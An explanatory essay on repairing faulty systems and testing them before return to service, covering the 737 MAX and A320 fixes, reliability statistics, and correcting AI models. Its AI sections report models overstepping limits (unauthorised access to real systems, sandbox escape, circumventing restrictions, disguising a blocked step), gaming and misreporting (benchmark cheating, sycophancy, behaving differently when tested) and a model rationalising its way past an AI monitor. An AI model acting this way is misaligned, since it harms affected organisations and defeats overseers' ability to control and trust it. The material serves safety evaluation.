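Boeing first changed the rules for activating and resetting MCAS, but the work grew as reviewers looked at the surrounding system. They found that a very unlikely failure inside a flight control computer could also move the stabiliser, and that pilots would have had to respond quickly. Boeing therefore made each of the two computers check the other's commands. When Boeing flew the new software, the two computers received slightly different data, which turned on a warning light that should have stayed off, and Boeing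 had to correct the patch before anyone approved it.

Ethiopian Airlines asked whether changing how MCAS used the sensors would affect other systems that used them, which was a request for a change impact analysis. The FAA replied in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) that it and Boeing had examined every system that used the sensor data, in normal operation and after failures, and found no effect. The new software was a complete replacement with its own part number, and the FAA certified it at Level A.

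Boeing also used the update to change how the autopilot behaves at low speed, which had nothing to do with the accidents. That may have been an improvement, but each unrelated change adds to what engineers have to analyse and test. Such changes are usually better left for a later version, unless a second approval would cost so much that the improvement would never be made.

### Clearing the aircraft and the pilots as well

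In November 2020 the FAA lifted the grounding and issued airworthiness directive 2020-24-02, a legally binding order that required much more than new software to fix the unsafe condition.

| What the FAA cleared | Condition for flying again |
|---|---|
| Software | New programs for the flight control computers and the cockpit displays |
| Wiring | More separation between certain wires that control the stabiliser |
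| Sensors | A test of both angle-of-attack sensors on every aircraft |
| Each aircraft | A readiness flight before any other flight, apart from permitted ferry flights |
| Crew procedures | New and revised emergency checklists |
| Pilots | Ground and simulator training, which the FAA required separately from the directive |

These conditions depended on one another. The software can compare two sensors properly only if both are calibrated correctly, so mechanics had to move each sensor to known positions and check its reading. When the software shuts MCAS off because the sensors disagree, the pilots need to know what the warning light means and how to handle the unreliable airspeed readings that may come with it.

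The FAA and Boeing re-examined the whole stabiliser system and found some wires too close together to meet a 2007 safety rule. The wiring had played no known part in the accidents, but a short circuit there could have moved the stabiliser without any software fault. One member of the public argued that this was a different failure from the one the directive was meant to correct, and that a checklist could deal with it. The FAA kept the requirement to change the wiring because the aircraft did not meet the rule.

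On the readiness flight, the crew had to fly with the flaps up at 20,000 feet or higher but did not have to perform any particular manoeuvres. Mechanics had to resolve any defects that appeared. Such a flight would normally never reach an angle of attack at which MCAS activates, so it could not show that the repair worked. That evidence came from analysis, simulators and test flights of the design. The readiness flight was useful for checking the individual aircraft, since two aircraft with identical software can still have different wiring faults or badly fitted sensors.

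New procedures can contain faults too. A draft of the checklist for unreliable airspeed included steps for when the captain's "or" the first officer's altitude reading was unreliable, but the steps should have been for when both were. The FAA corrected it after a public consultation and trials with airline pilots from several countries.

The FAA says it spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. It also set up a separate panel, which produced FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). The panel included FAA specialists and experts from NASA and the US Air Force, but nobody on it had worked on the original certification. The panel was satisfied with how all the findings it considered necessary for the return were resolved. European regulators did their own extended review and published EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) that January.

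### The objection that two sensors are too few

The FAA received about 230 submissions on its proposed order, thirty of them about the number of sensors. Critics, including families of the people killed in Ethiopia and the British Airline Pilots Association, wanted at least three. When two sensors disagree, the computer cannot determine which is wrong, but a third would let it reject the reading that doesn't match and keep working.

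The FAA replied that it is acceptable for MCAS to shut off when its sensors disagree, because the aircraft can fly and land safely without it. This is a good answer to the specific objection, since a third sensor is essential for a system the aircraft can't do without, and the FAA's tests found that it can do without MCAS.

The changes to the 737 MAX left two problems partly unresolved. If the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one of the two sensors, MCAS keeps using the other, and an undetected failure of that one could still cause a false activation. The FAA considers this combination extremely improbable, and found that pilots could control the single activation that would follow. A faulty sensor can also trigger a false stall warning, which shakes the control column and can continue after MCAS has shut down. Several pilots' unions wanted a procedure for silencing it. The FAA refused,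 partly because pilots would have to reach for a circuit breaker and might pull the wrong one.

Outsiders could not check the analysis behind these answers. The Ethiopian families and others asked for the safety assessment of MCAS, including its calculations of how failures could combine. The FAA said the law protected the assessment as Boeing's proprietary information, and that a public summary of nearly 100 pages had allowed people to make detailed technical comments. The summary did allow such comments on the design, but nobody can find an error in a probability calculation without seeing it. The public therefore had to rely on the regulators and on a panel that the FAA had set up and partly staffed. Relying on them mattered more because trust in the original certification was low. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* describes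 a report that concluded that schedule, cost and production pressures at Boeing had compromised safety.

### The A320 rollback

Boeing had no earlier version of the MAX software to go back to, because MCAS had been defective from the start. Airbus did have an earlier version of the A320's software when one of the jets suddenly pitched down in late 2025. According to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, the jet is understood to have been on a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark on October 30. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful.

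Airbus suspected the ELAC B L104, a version of the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* reports that Airbus attributed the problem to intense solar radiation, which could corrupt the computer's data. In the worst case, the computer could move the elevators (the control surfaces at the tail) enough to overstress the aircraft's structure.

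On November 28, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to return the affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before their next flight. An aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the order affected around 6,000 aircraft, and that newer ones needed only a software change but older ones needed new hardware. The fleet as a whole was never grounded. In the United States, about 550 of 2,007 registered aircraft were in the affected group, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of work for each.

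The regulators acted before anyone had established the cause. Even EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order more than seven months later, calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The directive also lets airlines install later versions without the problem, so they no longer have to stay on L103+. Airlines also had to amend their flight manuals, since restoring old software can leave them describing the wrong version.

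### When to roll back

A rollback is usually safer than a patch when the failure began with a recent update, the earlier version has a long record of good service, and the danger is too urgent for a careful repair. Engineers don't need to understand the fault completely if they have good reason to think the earlier version avoids it. The earlier version has also passed its tests, whereas a rushed patch is new code that nobody has used.

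A good record is weaker evidence when the trigger is rare. If intense solar radiation caused the A320's dive, years of uneventful flying with L103+ would be reassuring only to the extent that aircraft using it had been exposed to similar radiation. Engineers can reduce this doubt by testing both versions with corrupted data.

A rollback removes whatever the update had improved. AeroMorning calls the A320 case a paradox, because Airbus had designed L104 as an improvement. If an update also closed a security hole or corrected a dangerous fault, the rollback brings that problem back. Before choosing a rollback, engineers should therefore list every change between the two versions and decide which old problems they are willing to have again. They also have to check that the old version still works with current data and connected systems. For example, last year's version of a hospital's records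 software may be unable to read prescriptions saved in this year's format.

If the list contains something worse than the new failure, or if the fault was there all along, it is better to patch the system, and to restrict or stop it until the patch is ready.

### How often fixes are wrong

The best-known figures on faulty fixes date from 2011. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examined samples of fixes for faults that users had met after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the fixes, depending on the system, were themselves incorrect and affected users. Fixes for faults that depended on the timing of simultaneous tasks were incorrect most often, at 39%. Programmers who had never worked on the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

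Those numbers can't be applied directly to aircraft software, which goes through far more checking, or to programming teams today, whose automated tests are often better. But they are a reason not to assume a fix is correct just because a competent programmer wrote it and a colleague approved it.

Recent research has concentrated on patches written by AI models, many of which pass their tests but are still wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied patches that three AI tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from public software projects. The benchmark counts a fault as solved if the patch passes some of the developers' tests. The researchers ran all of those tests on the patches counted as correct, and 7.8% failed. A full set of regression tests would have caught these patches.

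The researchers also generated new tests to compare each AI patch with the human developers' fix. About 29.6% of the patches that had passed behaved differently from the human fix in some situation. Some of these could still be correct, since there can be several good ways to repair a fault. When the researchers inspected the patches that differed, they judged 28.6% to be certainly incorrect, which is about 8% of all the patches that had passed (0.296 × 0.286 ≈ 0.085).

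In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. They also rejected patches for poor style, so this figure is not an error rate, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025. The result still shows that experienced reviewers look for things the tests leave out.

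The value of each check depends on what the earlier ones missed. Suppose 20 of every 100 patches are wrong, and the tests pass all the good patches but catch three-quarters of the bad ones. Then 85 patches pass, and 5 of them, or about 6%, are wrong. Running the same tests again will not find those five, but a reviewer who knows the code well and has not seen the author's reasoning might, especially if they start from a list of everything that depends on the change.

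## Correcting an AI model and testing it again

A reviewer can list everything that depends on a change to a conventional program, but nobody can do this for an AI model. A language model computes each word of its answer from billions of weights, all of which were adjusted together in training. If the model flatters its users, usually no line of code causes this, and the weights that contribute to the flattery also contribute to its answers about chemistry.

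Researchers can sometimes find and weaken an internal pattern that goes with a behaviour. More often, they know only roughly what produced a failure. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that should have had no connection to the internet. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept explaining away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of this "biased reasoning" and found no definitive root cause.

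The company's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably made the model's biased reasoning worse. One version had trained partly on impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Another trained without these tasks and lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on tests of its conduct, but staff found it much more usable, and the company released it. Researchers later took a copy from midway through training and gave it more of the impossible tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The extra training therefore reduces biased reasoning, but the experiment does not show where the behaviour came from.

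### What each correction leaves unchanged

| Correction | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | The text the model receives before each conversation | The weights, and any tendency to misbehave that the new text doesn't suppress |
| Added filter or monitor | Which answers or actions get through | What the model attempts |
| Restricted tools | What the model can reach | What the model would do if the restriction failed |
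| Fine-tuning | The weights | Faults in the instructions, tools and surroundings |
| Rollback | The whole model, back to an earlier version | Any fault that the earlier version shares |

Changing the instructions is quick and easy to reverse, but it works only as far as the model follows them. A conflicting instruction elsewhere or a very long session can weaken their effect.

A filter blocks certain answers, and a monitor watches what the model does and stops or reports it. The monitor is often another AI model, which can make the same error as the model it watches. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It had read the model's reasoning and accepted its claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

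Restricting a model's tools is the most dependable correction if the restriction works independently of the model, as the Therac-25's new circuit did of its software. But someone has to set up the restriction correctly. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended.

Only fine-tuning and rollback replace the weights, and an older model is not always better. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs. Two older models did so in 56% and 70% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in none.

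### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Staff watched early use over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the effect. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

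A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update had passed its tests. OpenAI had checked the model's mathematics, coding and conversation, and had tested its safety mostly for harm by malicious users. It had also let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users.

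The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. The update's training had also rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Developers who test a model with the same signal used to train it will tend to approve whatever the training did. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately therefore could not show that the combination was safe.

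OpenAI then decided that problems with deception, hallucination (stating invented facts), reliability or personality could each block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user figures looked good. It had previously used its deception and hallucination tests mostly to track progress. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

This is a better rule, but it sets no threshold, so someone still has to decide how much unease among testers is enough. Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos 5 and also preferred the version people enjoyed using, a decision it now calls a mistake.

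### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a new model under monitoring. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company took the model out of use and brought it back.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, it spent an hour getting around a restriction, then published a result it had been told to share only inside the company. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task and disguised a step that a security check had blocked. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour. Its controls mostly judged actions one at a time,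 and each could look acceptable even if the whole sequence was not.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built incident-derived evaluations (tests based on failures already seen in use), and trained the model further. Staff had noticed that their models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and training for this skill produced a model that behaved properly for longer. So some apparent violations may have been closer to lapses, though forgetting doesn't explain why a model would disguise a blocked step.

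The company also added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. If the model seems to be getting around a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

Before restoring access, OpenAI staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access inside the company and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

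The replays are limited evidence. OpenAI gives neither the number of situations nor the share of misconduct caught before and after. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from 20% to 50% or from 50% to 95%. The model also did not always repeat its misconduct in the replays, because its behaviour is partly random and staff could not rebuild the surroundings perfectly. A run in which the model behaves well cannot show whether the monitor would have caught the misconduct.

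The severity ratings are also open to dispute. In one case the safeguards missed, the model tried to get into colleagues' machines without a good reason. In another, it tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and failed only because the command timed out. "Low severity" fairly describes the harm done, but the harm was low partly through luck. OpenAI built the safeguards, ran the replays and rated the misses itself, and an outside assessor might have rated some of them as more severe.

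After the return, staff kept adjusting the monitor so that it would interrupt people less often. OpenAI says this did not weaken the safeguards, but it does not describe repeating the replay with the adjusted version.

The decision was still reasonable because access stayed limited and monitored, and the company could pause it again. The evidence would not have supported a public release. In August, after another incident, OpenAI paused some of its training too.

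### What fine-tuning can break

Fine-tuning can make a model get questions wrong that it used to get right. Researchers call these errors negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a question about the loudest animal on Earth. An older model correctly answered "blue whale", but its successor answered "howler monkey".

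Average scores can hide negative flips. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before a change and 650 after it. It may have gained 50 correct answers and lost none, or gained 200 and lost 150. In the second case, *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the problem, divides the 150 negative flips by all 1,000 questions, which gives 15%. Sheng and Lu divide them by the 600 questions the old model got right, which gives 25%. The second figure is more useful to someone who already depends on the old model, because it is the share of the old model's correct answers that are now wrong.

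Sheng and Lu compared older and newer versions of small, openly available models. On one set of programming problems, each older version solved between 43 and 125, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those. These were general updates by the models' developers, so the figures don't measure how often repairs cause such failures. *MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on reducing negative flips (correct answers that become wrong after an update), reports more of them when the overall gain is smaller. A repair for one fault may barely change the average score, which is a good reason to compare the two versions answer by answer.

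Sheng and Lu found that the old model's difficulty with a question explained only part of the losses. No single warning sign worked for every task and every update. They also tried sending risky requests back to the old model. This could work after an ordinary update, but it is a problem after a repair because the old model still has the fault.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers described it in 2025, after models they had trained to write code with undisclosed security holes also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is uneven. A model may answer one question badly and another normally, so a handful of sample questions can easily miss the problem.

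Anthropic found a related effect when it deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its training tasks. In a simplified simulation of a cyberattack on an outside company, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight models without this deliberate training never did.

Corrective training that teaches good conduct is unlikely to have such a drastic effect. The risk is greater when developers reward the model for passing tests it can pass by cheating, because training meant to correct one failure may then teach a more general one.

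### Automated repairs of ten failures

Trying many repairs and checking each for side effects takes a lot of researchers' time, so some have tried to automate the work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) reported that an AI agent could fine-tune a model to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias, with little human help. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten failures in small models, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy, hallucination and revealing private information.

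For each failure, the agents proposed training methods, tried them for about half an hour on one processor, and received scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). They never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that raises a model from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the scores from the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven, so agents could not succeed by fixing only the easy cases. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If it brings no improvement on one benchmark, its total is zero.

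The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. In tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke misconduct over several turns of conversation, the repaired models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. A company that builds all its tests from a single incident should expect the same problem.

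The check for side effects was fairly weak. Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics, general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, and they rejected a method only if it caused a statistically clear drop in performance. They did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents also beat proposals from 28 human researchers, but the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the humans could not revise their ideas.

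The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and none of those became a reported method. Most involved rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents wrote training data that imitated the test or disguised a forbidden plan. Another copy of Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases, so the reviewer may have had the same blind spots as the agents.

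In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The researchers rejected attempts that made any of the ten failures significantly worse or made the model refuse harmless requests more often. This result is less convincing than the ones for the small models because Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on the same audit that produced the final score.

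### Replays and fresh variants

Replaying an incident shows what a model does in that situation and may show little about the next one. Anthropic replayed key moments from three of its incidents with newer models. At the moment when Mythos 5 had committed itself to an attack, Claude Opus 5 declined to continue every time. At the corresponding moment in another incident, it almost never declined. Someone who had replayed only the first incident would have thought the problem solved. (Each replay covered a single step and followed another model's actions, so neither result is a good estimate of what Opus 5 would do from the start.)

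In an invented example, a company's AI agent clears old files from shared drives, and it has deleted folders without asking their owners. A review of its past work finds 200 such cases. Developers use them to write training examples and fine-tune the agent. Before they start, a tester who is not part of the repair writes 200 variants of these cases. Some put the owner's name in a different place, some use another language, and some place the request late in a long session.

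| Test | Old model | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 200 replays of the original cases | 184 wrong deletions | 0 |
| 200 fresh variants | 120 wrong deletions | 9 |
| 200 routine requests where deleting is right | 2 needless refusals | 14 |

The replays suggest that the fault has gone, but the agent had practised on those cases, like a reactor operator who retakes a simulator test with the same scenario. The variants show that the fix works well but not completely, with the failure rate down from 60% to 4.5%. The difference between the replays and the variants is unlikely to be chance. If the repaired agent were equally likely to fail in either set, the probability that all nine failures would be among the variants would be less than one in 500.

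The result would be weaker evidence if the developers had replayed 20 cases ten times each. Suppose the agent always fails in 4.5% of situations and never in the rest. It would then pass all 20 cases about 40% of the time (0.955²⁰ ≈ 0.40), however often the developers repeated them. To learn about other situations, they would need to test more cases.

The tester reads the nine failures and finds that in seven, the owner's name appears only inside the documents. In the original cases, it was always in the folder's title. The agent seems to have learned to check titles, when it should have learned to find out who owns the folder. Needless refusals have also risen from 2 to 14, so the next round of training should include examples where deleting is correct.

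The tester deliberately chose difficult variants, so the 4.5% does not predict the failure rate in use, but it is still too high for unrestricted work. Until a second fix does better, the company can limit the agent's tools so that it moves folders to a holding area, where people can recover them for 30 days.

The variants are useful only if they stay out of training, and they can get in by several routes:

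- **Copying.** A developer adds a failed variant to the training examples. The tester can release failures for study, but then has to write new variants to replace them.
- **Logs.** The company trains on records of past use, which include the test runs. The tester should label those runs so that the developers can exclude them.
- **A shared author.** Someone asks the same AI model to write the training examples and the variants, and it produces near-copies. A search for similar wording catches some of these, but it is safer to have a different author.
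- **Selection.** The developers try 30 fixes and keep the one with the best score on the variants. Nobody has trained on the variants, yet the score is now too flattering. The tester needs a second set, unused until the final version is ready.

Chen and colleagues took similar precautions. The operating system blocked the agents' access to the hidden benchmark. Because the researchers had used that benchmark to choose which method to pursue, they used Petri for the final test of the chosen method.

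### When the model recognises the test

Like a train driver with an examiner in the cab, an AI model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, perhaps from an invented company name or an overly neat situation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. A developer who searches the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested will miss cases where the model recognises the test but doesn't mention it.

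The evidence that this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied the question with OpenAI in 2025. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often the models in that study acted covertly. It also cites later work on openly available models, in which similar changes had small effects at most.

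Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that some developers have already had misleading results. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misconduct fell to 0%. Researchers then weakened an internal pattern linked to recognising tests, and the rate rose to about 8%.

A repair can make a model better at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined successive versions of Olmo, an openly available model, and found that awareness of tests grew during fine-tuning on example answers and stayed stable afterwards. A fine-tuned model that fails less often may therefore have learned to behave better, or only to spot tests better. Developers should measure test awareness before and after a repair. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues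 rejected any method that increased test awareness.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built from its incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all the harmful runs, the models seemed to believe, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. The automated auditor was also trying to provoke them. But Mythos 5 had also described the real incident as fake, so the company can't dismiss the results.

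One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a way to measure realism. Researchers rebuilt 50 real coding sessions as tests and had a judge compare each test with the original session twice, switching the order the second time. If the judge can't tell which is real, the model under test may not be able to either.

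Developers can also build tests from real conversations, which is the nearest equivalent to an unannounced check. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. The new models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as they did in real use.

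The OpenAI researchers then compared this method with tests made from prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. They used both to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model. Where the rate changed by at least half, the old problem prompts predicted the right direction 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the ordinary conversations did so 92% of the time. Tests made from past incidents can show whether a model still fails in a known situation, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail in general.

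Forecasts based on ordinary conversations also have limits. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues predicted that one form of cheating with a calculator tool would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The main reason was that the simulation did not reproduce the real environment exactly, which was also a weakness of OpenAI's replays of its long-running model.

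Rare failures are also easy to miss in ordinary conversations. At the real rate, about 70% of samples of 1,000 conversations would contain no case of the calculator cheating. A test built from a known case puts the model in the relevant situation on every run.

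## How much error-free operation counts as evidence

An operator who returns after a repair usually does well at first, whether or not the repair worked, because most errors are rare. The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on how many chances the operator had to repeat the error, which are called demands. The robotaxi faces a demand each time it meets a stopped school bus, so miles driven without meeting one don't count.

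### Three divided by the number of demands

Suppose a car fails with the same probability *p* at every stopped bus, and that what happens at one bus has no bearing on the next. The probability that it handles *n* buses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, look for the rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

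(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a failure gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. A self-driving car that has encountered 30 buses without a failure could still be failing at about one bus in ten. After 300 buses the limit is one in 100, and after 3,000 it is one in 1,000. The 99% limit uses 4.6 instead of 3.

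The 95% means that a car with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a record this clean. It is not the probability that this car's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on how good the car was likely to be before anyone tested it.

### Four ways the limit can mislead

The demands have to occur in the same mixture as in real use. A controller who returns on quiet night shifts builds up a clean record that shows little about the morning rush.

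The demands also have to be independent. If a car drives past the same ten bus stops thirty times each without error, it has handled 300 demands, but they may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones. Salako and Zhao found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that wrongly assuming independence can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic, since software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test. They calculated limits that allow for doubt about independence and applied them to a safety system at a nuclear power plant.

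A period of error-free operation counts as evidence only if the operator stays the same throughout. Waymo's cars ran without error with the feature that later caused the school-bus failures, until a software release changed something else.

Finally, a count includes only the failures that people notice and report. If they notice only half of them, the true limit is about 6/*n*. At Sydney Airport, the tower staff decided that nobody needed to report the August 9 conflict, so a count based on their reports would have missed it.

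Automated systems have a similar problem. A car's safety monitor can brake when there is no danger, or fail to brake when there is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a log that doesn't distinguish these errors can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. In one of their examples, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If only 200 of those decisions involved danger, the monitor missed one danger in 100, although dividing by all 50,000 decisions gives one in 25,000. False alarms are also hard to identify, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show whether the car needed to brake. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

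### Testing a reactor's protection system

In the 1990s, a utility offered to show by testing that its nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown software would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The target was fairly modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup system without software. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the plan, and Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* mentions the same requirement for the protection system at Sizewell B in England.

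Real emergencies are too rare to provide enough tests, so the utility used a simulator to produce the sensor readings. Its engineers defined types of emergency, such as a broken pipe that loses coolant, and varied details such as the size and position of the break. They chose the mix to match the emergencies likely to occur at the reactor. The plan called for 5,000 demands without a failure, though 4,603 are enough for 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 demands, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01.

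If the software fails once and the testers carry on, they need 6,636 demands in total to reach the same confidence. But a regulator would not accept a reactor system with a known fault, even if the statistics were good enough. The utility would have to fix the fault, and someone would then have to decide whether to restart the count from zero.

### Whether the count may restart

Littlewood and Wright show that starting the same test again after a failure can be too lenient. Doing so gives the software no credit for anything it did before the failure, but it also ignores the failure, which is evidence about the quality of the software and of the people who wrote it. A failure on the third demand, for example, suggests that there may be more faults.

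Repeating the test also makes bad software more likely to pass by chance. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing the 4,603-demand test. If its developers made ineffective repairs and resubmitted it after each failure, it would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts (1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50).

Littlewood and Wright therefore propose rules that take earlier failures into account. They use Bayesian statistics, which start from a stated belief about the failure rate and update it as results come in. They start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The initial test then needs 4,602 demands without a failure, one fewer than in the classical calculation.

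The result depends on which target the regulator sets. A "rate target" requires 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A "survival target" requires a set probability that the software will get through its next *m* demands without failing. After *n* demands without a failure, that probability is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 4,602 such demands, the probability of getting through the next 1,000 is 4,603/5,603, or about 82%. The table uses this probability as the survival target so that both targets require the same initial test.

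| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands if the same test restarts | Under the rate target | Under the survival target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,680 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,681 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,648 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 5,079 |

A failure late in a test shortens the next test under the rate target, whereas any failure under the survival target makes the next test longer than the original. Littlewood and Wright prefer the survival target, partly for this reason and partly because a reactor's owner wants to know whether the system will fail during its working life. The survival target is also the better rule for a return to service, because a system should not get an easier test after a failure.

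Under both rules, the repaired software counts as exactly as reliable as it was before. This caution seems reasonable because nobody knows how much of the total risk came from the removed fault. It may have been very little, as with the switch that AECL replaced in the Therac-25. But the rules are also too generous, because they leave out the possibility that a repair makes the software worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge this but did not find an easy way to include it.

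### A fix that may not have worked

Engineers who have repaired a known fault often want to know something narrower, which is whether that particular fault has gone. Suppose they give the fix an 80% chance of having worked. If it worked, this failure never happens again. If it did not, the software still fails once in 100 demands. One more failure would settle the matter. After *n* demands without one, their confidence in the fix should be:

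0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

The last term, 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ, is the probability that the fix did not work and the software still handled n demands without an error. The table also gives the result for a fault that appeared once in 1,000 demands before the fix.

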